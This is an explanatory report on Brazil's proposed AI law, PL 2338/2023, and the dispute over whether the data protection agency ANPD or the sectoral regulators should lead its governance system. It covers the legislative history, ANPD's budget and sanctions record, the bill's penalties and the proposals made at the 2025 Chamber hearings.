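# Brazil's proposed national AI governance system (SIA) and the role of the data protection agency (ANPD)

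## The AI bill, the Chamber's committee and the regulators involved

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. Congress has had AI bills before it since at least 2019 but has not settled which public body should write the detailed rules for AI systems, inspect the organisations that build and use them, and penalise breaches. The main proposal, bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) 2338/2023, would rely on a network of regulators called the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA in Portuguese). Existing regulators would each keep their own field, and the federal data protection regulator, ANPD, would coordinate them. A second bill, PL 6237/2025, which the government sent to Congress in December 2025, keeps the network but puts a council of ministers at its head. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

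The dispute concerns companies that are already regulated. A bank that lets software decide on loans, for example, answers to the Central Bank for its lending and to ANPD for the personal data the software uses. An AI law would add duties for the bank's use of that software, and the Central Bank, ANPD or both would have to enforce them.

### What the bill regulates

PL 2338/2023 sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few uses, including social scoring by public authorities and autonomous weapons. It places extra duties on uses it lists as high-risk because they are likely to harm rights or safety, such as software that screens job applicants, decides on school admissions, assists in medical diagnosis or drives vehicles on public roads. Developers of these systems, and the deployers who put them to use, must keep documentation, take steps against discriminatory results and assess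 the likely effects on people's rights. People have a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system. Those affected by a high-risk system can also ask for an explanation, contest the decision and seek human review. A regulator would have to settle many of the details, such as what an adequate assessment contains, so the choice of regulator matters to the companies concerned almost as much as the duties themselves.

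### How the bill becomes law

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill, and a temporary Senate committee on AI examined it. Senator Eduardo Gomes was the rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the proposed text. The procedural record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists 244 numbered amendments, including Gomes's replacement text. The committee approved that text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December, with four senators recording their opposition. The Senate shelved seven other AI bills in the same vote. The text reached the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025.

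Under article 65 of the Constitution, the second house reviews what the first has passed. If the deputies approve the Senate's text unchanged, it goes to the President. If they reject it, the bill fails. If they amend it, it returns to the Senate, which can accept or refuse the changes but cannot write a third version. The President then has 15 working days to sign the bill or veto all or part of it, and Congress can overturn a veto by an absolute majority in each house.

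This order of events gives the senators the last word in Congress on any redesign of the SIA that the Chamber might adopt, since they could restore their own version. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, has treated that as a reason to negotiate first. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, June 2026) reports that he postponed the vote and made progress conditional on prior talks with the Senate.

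### The special committee

A special committee has to report before the Chamber's plenary can vote. The Chamber uses these temporary committees for bills that fall under several permanent ones. Motta created this one in April 2025, with 33 full seats plus one that rotates among the smallest parties. The acts that set it up, Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025), name 30 full members and leave four seats vacant. The largest group, six deputies, came from the PL, the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro. President Lula's PT had four and its ally PCdoB one. Thirteen came from four parties of the centre and right (União, PP, Republicanos and PSD), so neither the government's side nor the PL could approve a text without their votes.

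Both leading posts went to those parties. Luísa Canziani of the PSD chairs the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the PP is its rapporteur.

The timetable they presented in May 2025, Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), had four phases:

| Phase | Planned dates | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 10 June to 9 September 2025 | Ten public hearings in Brasília |
| Seminars | September to November 2025 | One in each of Brazil's five regions, and one international |
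| Report | By 25 November 2025 | Ribeiro's report and proposed text |
| Decision | November and December 2025 | Debate and vote in committee |

The 15 July hearing, one of ten, was about the structure of governance, particularly the SIA. It was the only one for which the plan listed ANPD and the regulatory agencies among the guests. Two hearings were about copyright and generative AI, and two were about infrastructure and incentives, including regulatory sandboxes (trials in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision).

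The committee did not keep to the plan. In July 2026, the trade publication Startupi reported in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) that the vote would wait until after the 2026 elections. Ribeiro was still working as rapporteur in August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

### ANPD: from a small office to a regulatory agency

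ANPD exists because of Brazil's general data protection law, Law 13.709/2018 (LGPD). The president of Brazil created the agency in December 2018 through a provisional measure, which has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress converts it. ANPD began work in November 2020, when its first president took office. According to ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), it started with 36 appointed posts, no career staff, everyone on loan from other public bodies, and a budget that came through the Presidency of the Republic. It could decide cases without anyone's approval but did not run its own administration. A 2022 law made it a separate legal entity, and since January 2023 it has come under the Ministry of Justice and Public Security, still with autonomy in its decisions.

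The larger change came with Provisional Measure 1.317 of 17 September 2025, which turned the National Data Protection Authority into the National Data Protection Agency, still abbreviated ANPD. Congress converted the measure into Law 15.352 on 25 February 2026. ANPD now comes under the general statute for federal regulatory agencies, and new directors serve five years instead of four. The board has five members, whom the President nominates and the legislature confirms. The new law gives the agency functional, technical, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy (ANPD, 2026). This matters for the AI debate because ANPD, which is supposed to coordinate the telecoms and health agencies, now has the same legal standing as they do, which it lacked when the Senate voted.

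ANPD received new duties on the same day as its new status. Law 15.211/2025, known as ECA Digital, requires online platforms to prevent and reduce risks to children, with provisions on age checks, parental supervision, games and advertising. A decree put ANPD in charge of enforcing it. Inspection of age checks began in June 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *ANPD começa a fiscalizar se empresas verificam idade de usuários online* (2026). Two further decrees of 2026 gave the agency work on the general duties of internet platforms and on violence against women online. AI would therefore be the third or fourth large task ANPD takes on within a couple of years.

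### Staff and money

The fullest public staffing figures for ANPD come from a presentation by its first president, *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Ortunho Junior, 2025). The agency grew from 50 civil servants in 2021 to 157 in 2025. Including contractors and interns, it had 218 people in September 2025.

ANPD depends mostly on borrowed staff, and two rounds of hiring should reduce this dependence. The first is for 213 temporary staff on contracts of up to five years, whom ANPD expected to arrive during 2026. The second will use a public examination to fill 200 permanent posts for data protection specialists in the agency's own career track. In 2025, 27.6% of ANPD's personnel turned over, which the agency counts as a success because its ceiling was 35%.

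By contrast, ANPD's discretionary budget, which is what remains after salaries and other compulsory spending, fell to R$14.0 million in 2025, after ranging from R$23.9 million to R$38.1 million over the previous three years. The government proposed about R$15.5 million for 2026, while Ortunho Junior put the agency's needs for that year at R$24.7 million without any expansion and R$39.0 million with it. ANPD mentions a larger 2026 budget in its annual report but doesn't give the amount, so it is unclear how much of the gap has closed.

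The same presentation compared ANPD with the other federal agencies. These are the figures for the three whose fields come up most in the AI debate:

| Agency | Field | Discretionary budget, 2025 | Proposed total, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatel | Telecommunications | R$280.2 million | R$276.0 million |
| Anvisa | Medicines and medical devices | R$226.6 million | R$231.3 million |
| ANS | Private health plans | R$107.7 million | R$122.3 million |
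| ANPD | Personal data, children online | R$14.0 million | R$15.5 million |

Anatel's discretionary budget in 2025 was twenty times ANPD's. This somewhat overstates the older agencies' advantage, since they have to pay for nationwide networks and physical inspections, but ANPD, the proposed coordinator, is still by far the least well funded of the four agencies.

### A short record of sanctions, and a busy 2026

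The LGPD lets ANPD fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement. ANPD can also issue warnings, order the deletion of data and suspend its processing. Public bodies are exempt from the fines but not from the other measures.

For years ANPD used these powers sparingly. Ortunho Junior counted six sanctions from 2021 to late 2025, with five more cases under analysis. An undated summary by the law firm TozziniFreire gives a different count, eight sanctions from 18 proceedings. It lists only one fine, of R$14,400 against a private company, and other measures against public bodies. ANPD was also slow. By its own account, it closed three sanction proceedings in 2023 and six in 2024, and the average time to a decision rose from 474 to 609 days. It closed none in 2025.

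ANPD became much more active in 2026. The lawyer Palhares (2026) counted 24 new sanction proceedings by the end of July. In June, ANPD was considering action against 21 public bodies and companies that had ignored orders on basic obligations, such as naming a data protection officer, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026).

On 25 August, ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for handling the data of children and adolescents without a valid legal basis. The fine could exceed R$50 million because it covers five infringements. ByteDance also has to delete the data and carry out a compliance plan, and it had ten working days to appeal to the agency's board. Ávila (2026), in *Como a multa de R$ 14 mil à Telekall escalou*, compares the case with that first small fine, on a company named Telekall,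 and argues that the law had always allowed penalties on this scale. In November the agency rejected an appeal by the chat platform Discord and kept its live streams suspended, as Jornal de Brasília's *ANPD rejeita recurso do Discord e mantém suspensão de transmissões ao vivo* (2026) reported.

ANPD has therefore shown that it will confront large companies, but not yet that it can get through its caseload. When Ortunho Junior's term ended in November 2026, 28 sanction proceedings were still under analysis and 78% of the total had not been concluded, according to *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026).

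### What ANPD already does about AI

Some of this work already concerns AI, because many AI systems use personal data. In 2024 and 2025, ANPD carried out 27 inspection activities on facial recognition. In a recent case involving state schools in Paraná, the agency found an inadequate legal basis for scanning pupils' faces, no proof of the system's benefits, and obstruction by the state's education department. Queiroz (2026) described the findings on 3 December in *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar*. ANPD also runs a pilot sandbox for AI and data protection with three start-ups.

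Rule-making has gone more slowly. The agency completed no new regulations in 2025, against a target of two. In its 2026 technical note, ANPD reported that one of the 19 items on its 2025–2026 agenda was finished and 17 were under way. For 2027 and 2028, it proposes rules on bias in automated processing and on the existing LGPD right to have an automated decision reviewed. Its advisory council has asked it to coordinate such rules with the future AI law.

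However, data protection law gives ANPD no authority over systems that use no personal data, such as software that balances the load on a power grid, no matter how dangerous a failure might be. Supervising AI of that kind would be new work for the agency. Ortunho Junior nonetheless listed preparing to become the SIA's central regulator among the agency's plans.

### The sectoral regulators

The other candidates are the bodies that already supervise industries that use AI. The Central Bank authorises and supervises banks and payment companies, so its supervision covers their credit models and fraud detection. The securities commission, CVM, oversees listed companies, investment funds and investment advisers, including those who rely on automated systems. Anatel licenses telecoms operators, manages the radio spectrum and certifies equipment.

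Two agencies regulate health. Anvisa decides which medicines and medical devices may be sold, including software that works as a medical device, such as programs that analyze scans. ANS supervises private health plans, which can use AI to process claims.

ANPD has already dealt with several of these regulators. It has cooperation arrangements with ANS and the competition authority, CADE, among others, and its inspection plan for 2024 and 2025 included assessing joint action with the Central Bank, Anatel and the national consumer secretariat. Each regulator applies its own law under these arrangements, whereas under the SIA they would all apply a common law, and ANPD would issue general rules that the others would have to apply in their own fields.

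## The Senate's design, 2023 to 2024: powers, coordination and penalties

The bill that Pacheco introduced in May 2023 did not include the SIA or name ANPD as regulator. It came from a draft by 18 jurists appointed by the Senate to work through earlier AI bills, according to *Insights into Brazil’s AI Bill and its Interaction with Data Protection Law*, a guest article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. The original text published by the Senado Federal left the government to designate a "competent authority" (article 32). The definition did not require independence, so almost any federal body could have qualified, including a department inside a ministry.

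Whichever body the government chose as the authority would have held most of the power. It would have written the rules, added uses to the high-risk list, and received companies' incident reports and impact assessments. It would also have enforced the law, and under article 36 only it could have imposed the penalties. It would, however, have had to consult a sectoral regulator before changing the high-risk list and keep a permanent forum for talking to the others.

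Over the next 19 months, the Senate gave ANPD the role but moved much of the power that came with it to the sectoral regulators.

### How ANPD was chosen

ANPD made its case early, publishing an analysis of the bill in July 2023 and a technical note that October. On 24 April 2024 Gomes, the rapporteur, presented a hybrid model in which one authority would coordinate sectoral regulators. He still left the choice of that authority to the government.

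A month later ANPD's *PL 2338* (2024) endorsed the hybrid model and proposed ANPD as its leader. The agency cited its mandate to protect a constitutional right that applies across the public and private sectors, and its technical and regulatory expertise. The first reason is weaker for high-risk systems that may use no personal data, such as those that control the water supply.

ANPD also wanted the law to protect the coordinator from political pressure. The April draft required technical, decision-making and financial autonomy. ANPD proposed adding functional and administrative autonomy, freedom from hierarchical control, and fixed terms during which the government could not remove directors. It pointed out that the coordinator would have to regulate the government itself. By December, the Senate had instead removed financial autonomy from the definition, leaving only technical and decision-making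 autonomy. ANPD gained much of what it asked for when it became a regulatory agency in 2026, but the AI bill itself would not guarantee it.

The agency did better on technical drafting. The December text includes, almost word for word, the agency's definition of general-purpose AI and its proposal that public bodies assess the impact of biometric identification before using it. The senators left out its suggestion to give the coordinating authority an explicit power to set extra rules on biometric systems.

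ANPD was the designated coordinator by June 2024, when Gomes presented two versions of his report. His supplement of 4 July, *Complementação de Voto*, only tidied up the draft's references to the agency. He rejected amendments that would have changed the authority's powers and the penalties, and said that the text already balanced the coordinator against the sectoral authorities. He also took credit scoring off the high-risk list, a change he had accepted in June but had failed to make in the text.

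Senator Mara Gabrilli, whose amendment dealt mainly with health, wanted companies under a sectoral regulator to report a serious incident only once, under that regulator's rules. In his *Complementação de Voto* of 28 November, Gomes accepted part of her amendment and strengthened the sectoral authorities' role in incident reports, risk assessments and the registration of high-risk systems. He presented this as a way to use the regulators Brazil already had.

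The last dispute over ANPD's role concerned companies that have no regulator. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus each proposed deleting the clauses that gave ANPD full powers over these companies, which they saw as an undue concentration of power. Marcos Rogério also wanted to delete one of the clauses. Without these powers, nobody would have enforced the law in large parts of the economy. In his *Complementação de Voto* of 3 December, Gomes kept the powers but reworded the text to make clear that ANPD would use them only where no sectoral authority existed.

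The plenary vote a week later was symbolic, with no formal count. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* reported that the approved version had ANPD coordinating the SIA.

### Who belongs to the SIA

Articles 45 to 54 of the consolidated text of 3 December set out the system. Senado Federal records two later changes. The committee accepted an amendment under which only a separate law could regulate online content in ways that may affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend content. The plenary then reworded article 44, which covers a public database of high-risk systems.

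Article 45 makes ANPD, the sectoral authorities and two committees part of the SIA. The bill defines the sectoral authorities as federal executive bodies that regulate specific sectors of economic or governmental activity, and leaves the government to name them by decree or similar act. Gomes refused to add three representatives of business confederations because he saw the SIA as a way to coordinate public bodies rather than a forum for interest groups.

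**ANPD** would have two different jobs. As coordinator, it would issue general rules for the whole country (article 46). Some of these would bind everyone, and ANPD would have to write them together with the other members of the SIA. They cover three subjects:

- the information that organisations must publish about their use of AI;
- the procedure and requirements for impact assessments;
- the procedure for reporting serious incidents.

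ANPD would also represent Brazil in international AI bodies, under the government's coordination, and receive anonymous complaints. Article 49 would let it audit high-risk systems, or order others to do so, and investigate these systems jointly with sectoral authorities. It could also require public bodies to explain how they use AI.

ANPD would also be the residual regulator. Article 47 gives it full power to make rules, inspect and punish in economic activities that have no regulator of their own. This would probably cover most companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since no existing agency licenses them. Article 33 supports this reading, because it would have ANPD approve codes of conduct for general-purpose systems and decide, together with the rest of the SIA, when to relax their developers' duties.

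**The sectoral authorities** would make specific rules for AI in their fields, inspect companies and punish breaches (article 48). Their rules would have to respect ANPD's general ones. They would also receive impact assessments, decide when companies may do a lighter one, and approve codes of conduct for their industries. They and ANPD could both run regulatory sandboxes. A sectoral authority that ran one would have to inform ANPD, which could comment on it but not veto it.

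**The two committees** would be advisory. ANPD would coordinate the Permanent Council for AI Regulatory Cooperation (CRIA), a forum for regulators and civil society. CRIA would produce guidelines, commission studies and suggest action to the rest of the SIA. ANPD would have to start from CRIA's guidelines when setting the general criteria for impact assessments. The Committee of AI Experts and Scientists (CECIA) would give technical and scientific guidance. Article 54 also refers to CECIA supervising the development of AI, but gives it no powers to do so. The articles that create the committees do not set the number of members or specify who chooses them.

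SIA members would have to give the competition authority, CADE, any information that might matter for competition law. CADE could also order developers of high-risk systems to open their training data when it had concrete signs of an infringement.

### High-risk uses, incidents and disagreements

Article 14 lists 12 high-risk uses. Article 15 lets "the SIA" add more if they meet at least one of 11 criteria, such as harm that is hard to reverse, a significant effect on vulnerable groups or a serious potential for discrimination. The SIA has no board that could vote on additions, so in practice each sectoral authority would draw up the lists for its own field under article 16, and ANPD would issue general guidance and publish everything in one consolidated list. Where there is no sectoral authority, ANPD would have to draw up the lists as well.

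Before adding a use, a regulator would have to analyse the likely effects of the new rule and consult the public, including the industries affected. It would also have to give companies a transition period. A company that thought its system was not high-risk could petition the sectoral authority. ANPD could order the reclassification of an individual system "in collaboration with" the sectoral authorities, but the text does not make clear whether they could block such an order.

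Companies would report serious incidents to the sectoral authority (article 42). These incidents include risks to life, interruptions of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. The authority would check how serious the incident was and could order the company to limit or reverse its effects. But the duty to report would start only once the authority had set a deadline and defined what counts as serious. If the authority was slow to do so, its whole industry could be left without a working duty to report, even after the law came into force.

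The bill has no procedure for settling a disagreement between ANPD and a sectoral authority. It defines the SIA as a system without hierarchy among its members, so ANPD could not simply overrule the Central Bank or Anvisa. The bill offers only agreements between regulators on who does what, joint investigations, and discussion in CRIA, all of which depend on consent.

The rules on which authority prevails could also support either side in a dispute. Article 25 gives both ANPD and Anvisa power over how often companies must update their impact assessments. Suppose ANPD required yearly updates, while Anvisa thought that every three years was enough for software that reads medical scans. Anvisa would have to observe ANPD's general rules under article 48, but article 16 gives sectoral authorities the prevailing say on technical and specific aspects of AI in their markets. ANPD could argue that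 the interval is a general rule, while Anvisa could argue that it is a technical one. If they failed to agree, someone outside the SIA, most likely a court, would have to decide.

### Penalties

Article 50 provides for six penalties:

- a warning;
- a fine;
- publication of the infringement, once confirmed;
- exclusion from AI sandboxes, or restrictions on taking part, for up to five years;
- partial or total suspension of the system's development, supply or operation, either temporary or permanent;
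- a ban on processing particular databases.

For a prohibited system, such as social scoring by the state, the regulator must at least impose a fine and, if the offender is a company, suspend some or all of its activities. Public bodies are exempt from fines but not from the other five measures. These penalties do not remove the duty to compensate victims in full.

The December text leaves the maximum fine unclear, although summaries usually give it as R$50 million per infringement or 2% of revenue. In the 2023 bill, a fine could not exceed R$50 million in total per infringement and, for a private company, could be up to 2% of revenue, which is close to the LGPD's capped formula. The December text inserts "or" before the 2%, and the sentence no longer quite parses. If R$50 million remains the ceiling, the percentage only matters for smaller companies. If the 2% is an alternative ceiling,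 a company with revenue of R$10 billion could be fined R$200 million for one infringement. The two readings give different maximums only for companies with revenue above R$2.5 billion, meaning the largest banks and technology companies. The words "limited, in total" favour the lower figure, but a court could read them either way.

The 2% applies to the gross revenue, excluding taxes, that the company's whole group earned in Brazil in its last financial year. A foreign developer's sales elsewhere would not count.

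Regulators would have to weigh 12 criteria when choosing a penalty. Some concern the offence: its nature and gravity, the damage, the advantage the offender gained or sought, and whether it is a repeat. Others concern the offender: good faith, cooperation, prompt correction, financial condition, internal safeguards and a policy of good practice. The penalty would also have to be proportionate, and the regulator would have to consider any other administrative penalty that has become final for the same act.

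That last criterion is the only protection against double punishment. It can reduce a second penalty but does not forbid one, and it does not help a company that faces two sets of proceedings at once. Senators tried several times to prohibit cumulative penalties for the same conduct, but Gomes rejected one such amendment in November and another in December. Under Article 50, the AI law's penalties do not replace those in the LGPD, the consumer code or sectoral laws.

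Under the December text, the central authority is no longer the only body that can impose penalties. Each regulator would punish breaches in its own field, after a procedure that gives the accused a full defence. After a public consultation, ANPD would write the common rules on procedure and on how to calculate penalties. The Central Bank, for example, would use ANPD's method to calculate fines under the AI law. In urgent cases, ANPD could order preventive measures before a case was decided, backed by fines for non-compliance. Article 50 mentions only ANPD in connection with this power, so it is uncertain whether a sectoral authority could do the same under the AI law.

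Under the July version, the chapter on supervision would have taken effect on publication, but the article on penalties only later. Gomes explained that businesses needed time to adapt before regulators inspected and punished them.

### A bank's credit model and a retailer's hiring tool

The 2023 bill classed a bank's use of AI to score loan applicants as high-risk, and the central authority would have supervised it. The December text no longer lists credit scoring as high-risk. It could arguably fall under another item, access to essential private services, but the senators' deliberate removal of credit scoring counts against that reading. The Central Bank could put it back on the list through the procedure in article 16.

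Unless the Central Bank classified the tool as high-risk, the bank would have only the basic duties of telling people they are dealing with AI, protecting their data and avoiding unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant would have no right to an explanation under the AI law, but would still have the LGPD's right to a review of automated decisions. If the Central Bank did classify the tool as high-risk, the bank would have to complete an impact assessment before using it and give applicants an explanation and a way to contest the result.

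In both cases the Central Bank would make the specific rules, inspect the bank and impose any fine under the AI law. ANPD could still audit systems with "relevant legal effects" even if they are not high-risk, and it could argue that refusing a loan has such effects. It could also fine the bank under the LGPD for misusing personal data in the model, so the bank could face fines from both regulators over the same model.

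A furniture retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants would have ANPD as its only AI regulator. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, and furniture shops have no sectoral regulator, so ANPD would write both the general and specific rules, receive the impact assessment and incident reports, inspect the retailer and impose any fines. Under the bill, the SIA and the labour ministry would draw up guidelines on AI and work, but this would not make the ministry the retailer's AI regulator.

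| | Credit scoring at a bank | Hiring tool at a furniture retailer |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | Not listed, but the Central Bank could add it | Yes |
| General rules | ANPD, with the other SIA members | ANPD, with the other SIA members |
| Specific rules | Central Bank | ANPD |
| Inspection | Central Bank, with possible audits by ANPD | ANPD |
| Incident reports | Central Bank | ANPD |
| Fines under the AI law | Central Bank | ANPD |
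| Fines under the LGPD | ANPD | ANPD |

The division is harder to apply if the bank buys the retailer's hiring tool. The use is high-risk, but it is unclear who would supervise it. Article 48 limits the Central Bank to its existing legal powers, which concern banking, not recruitment. ANPD's residual powers cover economic activities without a regulator, and banking has one. The two bodies could settle the matter through an agreement under article 46. Until then, the bank could dispute the authority of either.

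## The Chamber's hearings in 2025: who should regulate AI

The text the Senate sent to the Chamber did not define the "general rules" that ANPD could impose on other regulators, and it gave nobody the power to settle a dispute between them. The Chamber's special committee on the bill (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023) held 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. The first was an internal meeting on the work plan, and the other 11 included outside speakers. The hearing on governance, planned for 15 July, took place on 6 August.

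*Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) reports that 33.1% of speakers at the hearings came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society, and 15% from universities and technical bodies. At the governance hearing, 57% came from government and none from universities. The researchers work for Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights organisation that took part in the debate itself, arguing for a stronger ANPD in its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). They say that their review does not express the organisation's position.

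An analysis of the Chamber's 2025 hearings found that participants mostly looked for ways to use existing regulators. They repeatedly worried that the SIA's members would have overlapping powers and that ANPD would have too much to do.

### ANPD as a strong coordinator

The main argument for a strong coordinator is that companies need a single set of basic rules early. Data Privacy Brasil gave the example of impact assessments. Under the Senate's text, a sectoral authority could write its own rules for these assessments and then have to revise those rules when ANPD issued general ones, so companies in that sector would have to adapt twice.

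In September 2025 the organisation sent the committee a redraft of the chapter on the SIA and of the related articles. Its main changes would all strengthen ANPD:

- The list of subjects on which ANPD writes binding rules with the other SIA members would grow from three to five and become open-ended. The new subjects are the rights of people affected by AI, and minimum standards of transparency, explanation and auditing.
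- Sectoral authorities could make specific rules only on the basis of parameters that ANPD had already set.
- ANPD would regulate impact assessments first, and sectoral authorities would lose their power to decide how often companies must update them.
- ANPD could revise a sectoral authority's decision to class a use as high-risk.
- ANPD would have priority in opening inspections, and could invite sectoral authorities to join.
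- ANPD would have the last word within the administration on what the law means, including how far its own powers extend.

These changes would settle the disagreement between ANPD and Anvisa over how often to reassess software that reads medical scans, because ANPD's interval would apply. But every other regulator would also have to wait for ANPD to make rules. ANPD completed no new regulations in 2025. If it were as slow with AI, the Central Bank and Anvisa could not fill the gap with rules of their own.

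The redraft would make the competition authority, CADE, a full member of the SIA. It would let sectoral authorities decide when a company must have outside experts carry out or audit its impact assessment. The expert committee, CECIA, would get a balanced membership and a permanent secretariat, which ANPD would have to fund.

The federal management ministry also wanted a central regulator alongside the sectoral agencies. Its representative, Renan Gaya, spoke at a hearing on 16 September, summarised in *Informação Técnica* by two of the Chamber's legislative consultants (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025). Gaya argued that the public sector is too varied for a single approach, with 42 bodies already running 117 AI tools. He proposed requiring everyone to check a system's level of risk before using it, which the Senate's text only encourages. The coordinating authority would have two years to publish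 a simple method for the check. Data Privacy Brasil also wanted the check to be compulsory. Either version would give ANPD influence over the first step that companies in every sector take.

### Sectoral authorities in the lead

Dora Kaufman, who studies the social effects of AI, argued the opposite at the same hearing. According to Carneiro and Fernandes, she thought that participants at earlier hearings had already agreed on a leading role for the sectoral agencies, and that the bill failed to state this. She listed 13 bodies, from the Central Bank to the film agency Ancine, and wanted each to have the final say on AI in its own field.

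Ministries would regulate the sectors that have no agency, through departments created for the purpose. The SIA's members would elect one member to coordinate the system for two years. The coordinator would harmonise rules and spread good practice but leave regulation to the agencies and ministries.

Kaufman doubted that ANPD or any other central agency could learn enough about so many industries. ANPD's expertise is in personal data, which she said most AI applications do not use. She accepted that the agencies and ministries would need training before they could take on the work.

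Under her proposal, the coordinator would change every two years, leaving each one little time to build up a specialised staff. Ministers answer to the President, so they would lack the protection from political pressure that ANPD had wanted for the coordinator. Ministries' fields also overlap. Kaufman's list includes the labour ministry and the industry and trade ministry, and either could claim authority over the furniture retailer's hiring tool, which clearly falls to ANPD under the Senate's text.

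### A new regulator, or a larger role for Anatel

Some speakers wanted a new body to regulate AI. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, who withheld speakers' names, these speakers argued that existing regulators would be overloaded and have overlapping powers. Others replied that using existing bodies, such as ANPD and Anatel, would be cheaper and legally safer.

Among the named speakers, Virgílio Almeida, an emeritus professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, came closest to proposing a new body. He called for a national reference centre, like those in Singapore and the United Kingdom, to set protocols and limits for AI. But he also wanted the bill to value specialised sectoral bodies. Carneiro and Fernandes do not record him asking for the centre to have powers to inspect or fine.

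In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma (2025), a specialist in administrative law, made the most detailed case against a single AI regulator. She argued that no "super agency" could have the expertise or budget to supervise uses as different as monitoring dams, analysing clinical tests and managing road traffic. She also saw a considerable risk that industry would capture such an agency. Setting up any new body takes laws, a budget and recruitment by public examination, while existing agencies already have staff and procedures. A new coordinator that left the sectoral agencies in place would not have to supervise all these uses itself, but it would still need laws, a budget and new staff.

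The main argument for Anatel is its capacity. It has far more money than ANPD, and Palma used it as her example of an agency fully able to regulate AI. But Anatel's experience is in telecommunications, so Kaufman's objection to ANPD would also apply to Anatel if it supervised AI in other industries. Anatel gave its formal opinion later, in response to PL 6237/2025.

### What companies, cities and deputies asked for

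The companies that spoke on 16 September were more concerned with how much regulation they would face than with who would apply it. Marcos Ferrari, the head of the telecoms association Conexis, asked the committee to exempt the whole telecoms sector from the law. He argued that AI used to manage networks does not affect fundamental rights, and that operators are already heavily regulated. He praised Anatel for simplifying its rules, but the exemption would leave the agency with little to do under the AI law in its own sector.

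Jonathan Goudinho of IBM wanted the law to define vague terms such as "harmful potential", using scales of severity or probability. Such definitions would matter most if several regulators applied the same terms, since each could otherwise interpret them differently. He also asked for a presumption of compliance for companies that follow international technical standards.

Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, asked for state-owned technology companies to join the SIA. Its president, Alexandre Amorim, also suggested a provisional SIA to start applying the law. Serpro has built more than 250 AI tools, according to Carneiro and Fernandes, so as a member it would belong to the same system as the bodies that regulate it.

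Cities also wanted a place in the SIA. On 30 September, Rodrigo Corrêa spoke for a data protection forum of more than 60 representatives of municipal governments. In his slides, *Fórum de Proteção de Dados Pessoais dos Municípios* (Corrêa, 2025), he proposed keeping ANPD as coordinator and adding one body to represent the states and one to represent the municipalities. ANPD would have to consult them on rules of regional or local interest. States and municipalities could also propose rules suited to their own circumstances, subject to ANPD's approval. This would increase ANPD's workload and give it authority over local rule-making that it does not have in the Senate's text.

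The committee's chair, Luísa Canziani, described the regional seminars, which began on 10 October, as a way to explore successful uses of AI in Brazil. At the Fortaleza seminar on 24 November, Luizianne Lins, a deputy on the committee, called for a regulatory authority with strong public participation and opposed self-regulation by companies, according to the consultants' summary, Carneiro and Fernandes's *Informação Técnica* (2025).

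### Palma's legal opinion

Data Privacy Brasil commissioned Palma's opinion, which appeared in November 2025, two months after the redraft. Palma supported ANPD as coordinator but would give it less power than her client had proposed. She thought the coordinator should mainly provide a common structure and leave detailed regulation to the agencies that know each industry. She also thought the law itself should name the coordinator, which rules out Kaufman's elections.

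**What counts as a general rule.** Palma warned that ANPD could read this undefined term broadly enough to take over the sectoral authorities' work. She proposed limiting general rules to four purposes:

- matters that a law expressly assigns to ANPD;
- a minimum standard for exercising the rights in the bill;
- safeguards against systemic risks and emergencies;
- coordination of the SIA.

ANPD could, for example, set a deadline across all industries for answering requests for an explanation. A rule on how to test the accuracy of a program that reads scans would be much harder for ANPD to justify.

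Within these limits, ANPD would decide alone. Many of the bill's provisions have it act "in collaboration with" the other members, and Palma asked what would happen if one of them disagreed. She proposed defining collaboration as any non-binding exchange, formal or informal. Anvisa could then object to an ANPD decision to reclassify a medical system as high-risk, but could not block it. Powers the bill describes as joint, such as joint investigations, would still need everyone's agreement.

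Palma accepted that ANPD should have full powers over any economic activity that has no regulator. Without this rule, she argued, the government could free an industry from AI regulation by abolishing its agency. She would keep this role for ANPD but drop the term "residual regulator", which has no settled meaning in Brazilian public law. The role would matter mainly for private business, because a public service always has some senior official or body responsible for it.

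She was concerned about whether ANPD could do the job. The role could extend to every unregulated activity in the country, including ones that do not exist yet, and an industry could be regulated on paper but not in practice. She suggested that ANPD help create new sectoral authorities and train bodies that could become regulators. She also raised the idea of letting industry self-regulators fill some of the gaps, with ANPD's authorisation and supervision. That would reduce ANPD's workload, but it is close to what Luizianne Lins opposed.

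Palma's first step in settling conflicts between regulators is to find them before a rule takes effect. ANPD would keep a public online agenda of all AI rules being prepared across the SIA. Any SIA member could comment when another member opened a rule-making process, and again when that member published a revised draft after public consultation. The comments would not be binding, but two regulators that found an overlap could agree to write a joint rule.

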